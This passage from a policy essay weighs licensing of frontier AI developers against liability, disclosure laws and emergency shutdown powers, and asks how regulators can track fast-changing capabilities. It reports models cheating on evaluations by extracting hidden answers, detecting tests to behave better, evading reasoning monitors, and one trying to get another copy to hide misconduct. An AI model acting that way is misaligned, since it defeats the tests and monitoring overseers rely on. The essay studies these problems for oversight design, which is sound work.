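Under every position described so far, either the developer or its verifier holds a licence or approval that officials can withdraw. Opponents of licensing would let companies build AI without permission. They would make developers pay for the harm they cause and disclose what they know about the risks. They would also help the rest of society protect itself, and let the government stop a model only when it can justify doing so.

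### Power, competition and knowledge

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made an early version of this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), partly in response to the licensing paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, cannot guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. A regulator that insisted on that guarantee would have to keep the full model away from almost everyone. The few companies and officials who still had access would gain great power over everybody else. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development open.

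The power to revoke a licence can influence a company even if nobody uses it. Firms agree to most of the FCA's restrictions, probably because they know it could impose them anyway. An official with similar power over an AI developer could ask it to change how its model answers political questions, and the company might agree without a court ever learning of the request. A financial adviser who gives in to such pressure affects a few hundred clients, whereas a change to a popular AI model affects what millions of people read.

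Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. Suppose meeting the conditions requires staff who cost $60 million a year. That is 0.6 percent of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion, but 12 percent for one earning $500 million. A law can exempt small companies, as most of the proposals do, but a growing company would then face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

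The companies' lobbying is mixed evidence on this point. OpenAI's chief executive asked for licensing in 2023. Two years later, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet lobbied against a much lighter California law, saying they preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic then supported a similar law in Illinois, the Daily Herald reported. Large developers do not support every rule, but even a rule they did not ask for can favour them.

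Neel Guha and colleagues raised the objection about knowledge in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), which examined whether governments could make disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing work for AI. They doubted that a licensing agency would have the criteria it needed to track real danger, or staff able to apply them. Their doubt about criteria now applies more to deception than to hacking. They also found serious problems with disclosure and auditing, so their work does not simply favour the alternatives to licensing.

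### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, stated the position most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to change society as electricity did, over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. They argued for resilience instead of "nonproliferation", by which they meant licensing and other policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI.

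Critics of nonproliferation argue that it becomes harder to enforce as knowledge spreads and the cost of training a given model falls. If it fails, a society that relied on it will have few other defences. Nonproliferation also leaves people dependent on a small number of models, so a flaw in one can affect thousands of products at once.

Resilience means improving society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, whoever builds the model. A request for a persuasive email often contains nothing to show whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster, but an email provider can scan for suspicious links and block the sender. Governments can also pay to fix flaws in widely used software before attackers find them. Narayanan and Kapoor also supported incident reporting and whistleblower protections, so that policymakers would learn about problems early.

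They have kept to this approach as AI has advanced. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

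The argument is most convincing where defenders can act quickly. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but developing and distributing a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer. A government can also build resilience and license developers at the same time. The two conflict mainly when licensing keeps useful models away from defenders.

### When liability works better than regulation

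The economist Steven Shavell set out four conditions for choosing between lawsuits and prior regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work better when companies know more about a risk than the regulator does, and when regulation would be expensive to administer. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or might escape being sued for it.

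The FRONTIER Act and the New York and Illinois laws all set the threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 billion. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million would have to spend two years' worth to pay for that much damage. The largest developers could afford it, but no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions.

Whether a developer will be sued depends on whether anyone can trace the harm to it and prove that it was responsible. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks carried out by its AI agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. But investigators might never discover that a terrorist had used a particular model to design a virus, and if they did, the developer could blame the terrorist.

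These two conditions affect how much a company will spend on safety. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *H* the harm it would do, *W* the most the company could pay, and *q* the chance that a court would make it pay. The expected harm to society is *p* × *H*, but if *H* is greater than *W*, the company expects to pay only *p* × *q* × *W*.

Suppose a safety measure costs $3 billion and halves the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, from 2 percent to 1 percent. It saves society an expected $10 billion. A company that could pay at most $200 billion, and had an even chance of escaping liability, would save only an expected $1 billion. The company would be better off without the measure, even though society would gain more than three times what it costs.

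A developer usually knows more about its own model than a government does, which favours liability. But developers have been surprised by what their models can do, and a government may know more about which terrorists or foreign spies would try to use them. If neither understands a risk, this argument for liability is weak.

Administrative costs matter less for AI than for most industries because there are very few frontier developers. Regulating every driver's decisions, by contrast, would cost far more than hearing lawsuits about accidents.

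Under Shavell's conditions, liability suits limited harms that happen often and have an identifiable victim, such as an AI agent damaging a company's database. For rare catastrophes, the first two conditions favour regulation in advance. Shavell thought the law could use both liability and regulation.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes extending developers' liability. If a model caused a small harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had taken. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. The proposal could make companies more careful before a disaster, but only if smaller accidents of the same kind came first.

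Lawmakers can also weaken liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Such a law would remove much of the pressure that opponents of licensing rely on.

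### The state disclosure laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require frontier developers to disclose information but not to hold a licence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma": acting too early could entrench rules that don't work, while waiting could leave society exposed. Disclosure gives governments evidence for deciding what to do next. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

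The three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put most of their duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a report on each new or substantially modified model they release. They must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

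| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
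| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Power to suspend a model | None | None | None |

California can seek penalties if a large developer fails to publish the required documents, makes false statements about its compliance or does not report an incident, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law does not let members of the public sue over these violations. It also sets a high threshold for which incidents companies must report. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of tighter regulation want the law to cover more incidents in which AI agents hack other companies without causing death or injury.

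Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can also seek a penalty when a large developer breaks the safety framework it wrote for itself. But the developer can weaken that framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that becomes less safe can stay within the law by lowering its standards.

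New York's registration rule looks more like a licence, but it gives officials no power to reject a developer's filing because the company is unsafe. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

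New York is preparing to enforce its law. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to pursue violations, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer with a weak framework could therefore follow it carefully and pass.

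None of the three laws gives officials a new power to suspend a model or stop a developer from building the next one. The New York law preserves remedies under other laws, so a court might still order a company to stop an unlawful activity. The state would need to find a suitable law and prove that the company had broken it.

### An emergency order without a licence

The government could keep the power to stop a dangerous model without requiring a licence to build one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to do this in July 2026. Many of its supporters want stricter laws, but the bill also suits people who oppose licensing, because nobody would need permission in advance.

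The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the system from running and shut it down completely. They would also have to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it.

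The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could be:

- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from the tools that monitor it
- a loss of control, which includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

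The order must be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending some accounts to a complete shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

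The bill's threshold for acting might cover even fairly minor misbehaviour, since a coding agent that cheats on a task is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, which could count as a loss of control. But the bill also requires that an incident has already happened outside structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, it might therefore miss a case like the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which began during an internal test. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a wider power than the one in the bill, covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

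The revenue test may also leave a gap for new models. If "technology" means a particular model, the bill would not at first cover a model released this year, because that model earned nothing last year. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill's passage and could close the gap then.

As of 26 November the bill was still in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

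California is considering a power to act earlier. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let officials order a model shut down when there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The legislature would first have to pass a law. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

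The same recommendations go well beyond what opponents of regulation want. The state would also set mandatory safety standards and could limit the use of AI to develop better AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Newsom has also signed SB 813, the bill on independent verifiers that the legislature did not pass in 2025.

### Who has to justify what

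If the evidence about a model's safety is evenly balanced, a licensing regulator could refuse permission because the developer had not shown that the model was safe. Under an emergency power, the developer could keep using the model because the government had not shown that it was dangerous, and the public would bear the risk that it was.

An emergency order also addresses a particular danger, whereas losing a licence can stop everything a company does. The government would have to justify each order, so officials would have less chance to demand unrelated favours than they would when a licence came up for renewal. They could still threaten an order, but the threat would be weak without evidence of an incident.

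The Kill Switch Act follows this principle only in part, because its orders have no end date. After the 60 days for going to court, the bill would give the company no specific way to have an order lifted. Final orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire unless the government made a new finding.

Without licensing, however, the government may know very little when it has to decide whether to intervene. A regulator that licenses developers can inspect them regularly and ask for information before renewing their licences. An official who first hears of a model after an incident must find out, while the danger continues, what the model can do, who is using it and whether a shutdown would interrupt a hospital or a power company. Disclosure laws help only if they require companies to report the information officials would need.

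### Harm that nobody can repair

Supporters of licensing reply that a court can make a developer pay for a damaged factory, but some harms, such as deaths in a pandemic, are irreversible. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no working court in which to sue. The threat of damages would also do little to deter a company that expected a disaster to destroy it anyway. Resilience has a similar limit, because a society must survive a harm to recover from it.

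Opponents of licensing can answer that it may also do irreversible damage. A government that decides who may build a general technology might use that power to weaken its political rivals and stay in office. Licensing could also delay medical discoveries, and people who died in the meantime could not be compensated either. These harms count against licensing, but opponents still have to explain what would prevent a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

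An emergency power deals with irreversible harm better than liability does, if officials can use it before the harm happens. California's proposal would allow that, but the Kill Switch Act would require an incident first. Irreversible harm is therefore a strong argument against relying on lawsuits alone, but it does not prove that developers need a licence. A government might prevent some of the same disasters with compulsory security standards and a power to act on early evidence.

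### The May model without a licence

In the running example, a developer is internally using a model that can hack other people's software. Under the California law, the developer would have to include any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use in its next summary to the state. If it sent the last summary in April, the next might not arrive until July. Because nobody has died or been injured, the developer would probably have no incident to report. California could seek a penalty if the developer lied about its safety measures, but could not order it to restrict the model.

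The Kill Switch Act would not help yet either, because there has been no incident, and the bill might not cover a model that the company does not offer to others. California's proposed emergency power could apply, but officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent threat, and so far only the company has that evidence.

Suppose an agent using the model breaks into a hospital supplier in June and does $5 million of damage. The supplier could sue, and the company would probably pay without difficulty. Under Weil's proposal, the court could add much larger damages if the same failure might easily have shut down hundreds of hospitals. The company would then have a strong reason to restrict the model, though a licensing regulator might have done so a month earlier.

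An opponent of licensing would argue that the developer could use the same model to find flaws in hospital software and help fix them before criminals had a model as good. A regulator that limited the model to a few named staff in May would slow that work.

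## Can fitness be defined when capabilities change within months?

An examiner who returns to an AI developer after a year may find a model that does work its predecessor could not attempt, and old tests that every new model now passes. A bank usually changes little in that time. A regulator of AI developers therefore has to decide how often to re-examine them, and whether it can state a criterion for fitness that will still make sense at the next examination.

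### How far a model can move between reviews

Suppose a regulator measures a capability when it grants a licence, and the capability of the developer's best model doubles every *d* months. At a review *T* months later, it will be 2^(*T*/*d*) times the approved level. To limit growth to a factor of *k*, the regulator must hold the review within *d* × log2(*k*) months.

If a capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews. Over 48 months, the life of some EU certificates for high-risk AI, it could grow 4,096-fold. A regulator that accepts only 50 percent growth between reviews would have to repeat them every ten weeks.

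Four months is close to the doubling time of the "time horizon", a widely cited measure of how much AI models can do on their own. METR, which publishes the measure, explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has a model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert an hour, however quickly the model itself works.

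The estimated doubling time depends on the period covered. In January, METR (2026) put it at 131 days for models released since 2023, but 89 days for those released since 2024. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the fit METR was using in October gave 129 days for the longer period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

| Doubling time | Growth in 4 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 48 months |
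|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 129 days (models since 2023) | 1.9 times | 7.1 times | about 2,600 times |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 2.6 times | 17 times | about 90,000 times |

The last column is not a forecast. A model that began with a one-hour horizon and improved 4,096-fold would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two working years, and METR has no such tasks to test it with. But a four-year certificate for a frontier developer would clearly have little relevance to the models the developer was using by the end.

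The review also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation, and a full review of a company would take much longer. If a review starts *T* months after the last decision and lasts *r* months, growth between decisions is a factor of 2^((*T* + *r*)/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of four months, a regulator that spent three months on each review and wanted to limit growth between decisions to one doubling would have one month between finishing one review and starting the next.

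The doubling time can also shrink. METR put the recent speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would fall to about two, and yearly growth would rise from eight times to about 50 times. Outsiders cannot easily check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) treated as most informative. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of a wider acceleration in three of four measures.

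A law that fixed the review interval in months could therefore be out of date before the first review. Lawmakers could instead fix *k*, the growth they would tolerate, and have the regulator recalculate the interval *T* whenever the estimate of *d* changed.

### What the number leaves out

A model's danger does not necessarily rise with its time horizon. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. They do not measure whether a model knows how to make a virus more infectious, or whether it would deceive its developer.

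A small gain can also matter a great deal. If a cyberattack has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the attack 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the attack 82 percent of the time, although a test of single steps would show an improvement of only four points. Conversely, the overall risk may fall even as a model becomes much better at long programming tasks, if its developer improves security enough.

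Performance on a benchmark can differ greatly from performance at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company data that AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks imply tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

That is a strong reason to distrust the level, but abilities at work are also growing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it reached 35 percent in October. October's agents therefore did better than March's did on tasks half as long, which means the horizon at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. Even on this evidence, the horizon would more than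 double between yearly reviews.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A regulator that knew only a model's overall score could not tell that the model was excellent at programming and poor at designing evaluations.

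Another test shows how quickly a limit can go out of date. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

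In March, a law forbidding the release of any model that scored above 75 percent might have seemed unlikely to block any model for years. Eight months later it would have blocked Claude Fable 5.2, though the score is no evidence that the model is dangerous. The law would have blocked or allowed GPT-6.2 Astra depending on which setup the regulator used.

### A trend is easier to establish than a limit

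METR (2026) had a worse version of this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The choice of how to score cheating alone changed the estimate by more than four doublings, equal to about 18 months of progress at the four-month rate.

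Smaller measurement choices also affect the results. METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. In Metavert's figures, the size of each increase depends heavily on the success rate a regulator picks. At 50 percent success, the horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later in February. At 80 percent, it rose only from 49 minutes to 70 minutes. With an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April, the 50 percent horizon rose by less than half, but the 80 percent horizon rose to about three hours. A rule triggered by a doubling of the horizon would therefore have caught Opus 4.6 if it used the 50 percent rate, and Mythos Preview if it used the 80 percent rate.

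Equal multiples also do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A limit on the multiple would therefore be stricter at some levels than at others.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in those human completion times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people on the harder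 tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Time horizons can therefore help a regulator decide how often to check a developer, but they are not good enough to determine whether the developer is fit. A developer that crosses a limit on this measure should face a review, and any more serious action should depend on what the review finds.

### When the model recognises the test

A regulator wants to know how a model will behave in real use, but most of its evidence comes from tests. That evidence is weaker if the model can detect that it is being tested. In a 2025 study, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being evaluated.

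Newer models seem to detect more often that they are being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model could detect when it was under evaluation. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

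A test can become much less useful if dangerous models recognise it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five models submitted to a regulator is dangerous, meaning it would misbehave badly in real use. Safe models pass the test 95 percent of the time, and dangerous models that do not recognise it pass 10 percent of the time. A model that passes then has a 2.6 percent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test and behave well enough to pass 80 percent of the time, that chance rises to 17 percent, only slightly below the 20 percent rate among all submitted models.

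A lower rate of misbehaviour in tests can be a bad sign. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. The incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR might become more worried if later models seemed to misbehave much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. If a licence required a model to misbehave in fewer than 1 percent of tests, a developer could meet the requirement either by fixing the problem or because its model had learned to hide it.

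METR concluded that a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule out the second possibility, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. A regulator could make that access a condition of the licence and use the fitness test to examine the company's monitoring directly. For example, the regulator could make a model misbehave in 100 ordinary-looking work sessions and require the company's monitors to catch at least 95. The requirement could stay the same for every model, though the company would have to repeat the exercise for each one.

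### Judging the holder as if it were applying today

Regulators of slower-changing industries have also had to write criteria that could change over time. Section 186 of the US Atomic Energy Act allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revoke a licence over conditions, revealed by a report, an inspection or any other source, that "would warrant the Commission to refuse to grant a license on an original application". The Commission can therefore ask whether it would license an existing plant on a new application, and does not need a separate standard for existing plants.

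For AI, this test would let the standard for existing developers rise with the standard for new ones. It would also make every licence depend on the regulator's latest opinion. A company that had spent billions of dollars on a reactor would find that insecurity hard to accept, and the Commission's own backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits its power to impose new requirements.

The 1988 version of the rule generally lets the Commission require changes to an existing plant only if they would substantially increase overall protection and the benefit justifies the cost. The cost test does not apply when a change is needed to meet existing requirements or to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, or when the Commission redefines what protection is adequate. A federal appeals court struck down the previous version in 1987 because it could have allowed the Commission to consider cost when setting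 the adequate level of protection.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Commission's staff recommended filtered vents for certain American reactors, although their calculations did not show that the benefits exceeded the costs. In 2013 the Commission ordered stronger vents without requiring filters, and in 2015 it dropped a proposed filtering rule. Existing plants therefore kept designs that the staff wanted to improve.

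AI developers have a weaker claim to this protection. The owner of a reactor must operate the same design for decades, whereas a frontier developer replaces its best model within months and can build a new requirement into the next one. The cost test would also be hard to apply. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a valve fails, but nobody can yet say how much a better test for deception reduces the chance of a catastrophe. If the regulator had to quantify the benefit, it could rarely demand anything new. An AI law could keep a minimum standard that developers must meet whatever the cost, and give them a few months' notice of requirements above it instead of applying a cost test.

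### Following the best in the industry

The EU updates the permits of large industrial plants, such as refineries and steelworks, to reflect what the best plants achieve. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, experts from governments, industry and environmental groups review the "best available techniques" for each industry, and the European Commission publishes conclusions. Within four years of publication, national authorities must reconsider the affected plants' permits, update them where necessary and ensure that the plants comply. An authority can allow weaker limits if a plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate.

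This method does not require anyone to know what level of pollution is perfectly safe. It also partly addresses the complaint about fair notice, since a company can see that others have already met the standard. If one AI developer showed that it could run its business with 20 employees able to copy a model's weights, a regulator could ask the others why they needed 200.

But the best technique available for AI may not be good enough. A developer may not know how many deceptive acts its monitors miss, whereas an engineer can measure how much sulphur a filter leaves in the smoke. Leading companies would also be reluctant to share their methods with rivals, though each would want to persuade the regulator that its own was the best.

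The timetable would also have to be far shorter. The EU's reference document for large power plants dated from 2006. New conclusions followed in 2017, and existing plants had until 2021 to comply. With a four-month doubling time, there would be 12 doublings in the four years allowed for compliance.

### Reopening the case when its reasons fail

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, ties the review of a model to the developer's reasons for accepting its risk. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers that have signed its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models when they put the model on the market. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risk acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer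 hold.

The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The code gives examples:

- The model's capabilities have changed, perhaps through further training or access to new tools.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
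- New findings cast doubt on the earlier tests, or better tests have become available.

If the developer itself is changing the model, it must finish updating the model's report before releasing the new version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If capability doubles every four months, it could grow by a factor of 2.8 in that time.

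These triggers cover changes that a compute threshold would miss, and they do not require the developer to predict what it will change, as an FDA change control plan does. They also cover obsolete tests, which the FRONTIER Act would address by revoking the verifier's licence. Of the three methods, this one could respond fastest, and it responds to the facts that made the model acceptable. However, a model used only inside a company might have no report to update, so this method might not cover it.

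The main weakness is that the developer writes the justification and is the first to judge whether it still holds. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, questions and framing.

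New facts cannot easily undermine a justification that rested on little evidence. A regulator using this method for licences would have to reject vague justifications at the start and require the developer to name results that would invalidate its justification, such as the model passing more than 30 percent of a set of hacking tests.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin mainly with high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier AI safe and secure. Regulators and outside experts would closely oversee how developers followed these principles, while governments urgently built up expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time, though some could be detailed rules from the start.

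The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and a government that rejects them may prefer more rules. One is that the risks are changing rapidly and nobody understands them well, which the measurements of 2026 support. The recommendation also assumes that regulators have limited expertise, and that they are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. These two assumptions are in tension, because an official who cannot design a good test for deception may also be unable to tell whether a company's test is any good. METR's review of Anthropic's report shows that outsiders can find serious flaws in a company's reasoning without a detailed rule to apply, but METR's staff are specialists whom a new regulator would struggle to hire.

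The expected move from principles to rules also suits some criteria better than others. Rules on who can copy a model's weights could become more exact as inspectors gained experience, but capability has become harder to measure. METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025, and by May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A regulator that had written a 20-hour limit into a rule would have had to go back to a general principle after about a year.

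A law could require every developer to be able to detect serious misbehaviour by its models, and let the regulator publish the accepted ways of proving this ability. The regulator could add and withdraw tests every few months. Developers would know at any given time how to comply, and the duty would remain when a test stopped working.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Before governments license any developers, an outside team could assess a group of them every month for a year against the same criteria and record how often its conclusions changed. If they rarely changed within six months, two reviews a year would be enough, even if benchmark scores were rising quickly. If they often changed within a month, no practical schedule could keep up, and the law would have to rely on specific events to trigger reviews.

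Developers could also compare how often each model misbehaves in tests with how often it does so in real work. If the two rates stayed close over several generations of models, test results would be sound evidence of fitness. If misbehaviour fell in tests but not in real work, good results before release should count for very little.

It would be just as useful to know whether different officials interpret a broad principle the same way. A government could give ten independent panels the same file on a developer, with the company's name removed, and ask whether the developer's precautions were adequate. If nine agreed, the principle would be definite enough to use. If they split evenly, a company could keep or lose its licence depending on which panel reviewed it. The panels would probably agree more about security than about the risk of losing control of a model, so a licensing law could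 make security a condition years before it did the same for control.

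## Can a regulator learn of the change in time?

Events can trigger a review only if the regulator hears about them. In three recent cases, somebody knew about the problem well before a regulator acted on it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had most of the facts but were slow to use them. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, did not clearly pass on what it knew. At OpenAI, different teams each saw part of the problem, and no federal agency saw any of it.

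### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It failed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) completed a review of its own supervision of the bank, using staff who had not taken part in that supervision.

The Federal Reserve sorts most banks by size and applies stricter standards to those with $100 billion or more in assets. Silicon Valley Bank joined the stricter group in February 2021, and its supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20. But the rules gave the bank a long transition period, and the Federal Reserve delayed its first ratings under the large-bank system until August 2022, 18 months after the move.

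In November 2021 the new team issued six findings about serious problems with the bank's liquidity, which is its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. But supervisors had rated the bank satisfactory only that July, and staff questioned whether it would be reasonable to change the rating so soon. Supervisors first downgraded the bank in August 2022. They then took more than seven months to draft an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

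The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to Silicon Valley Bank since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022, about triple the number at similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 examiners also noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

The supervisors therefore had enough information to act earlier, though they underestimated some of the risks. The Federal Reserve blamed a culture of consensus, in which staff kept gathering evidence, and a policy shift that had increased the burden of proof on supervisors. The new team also saw the bank as well managed because of its old rating. A regulator that approved an AI developer in January could find it just as awkward to call the company unfit in May.

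### Cruise

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

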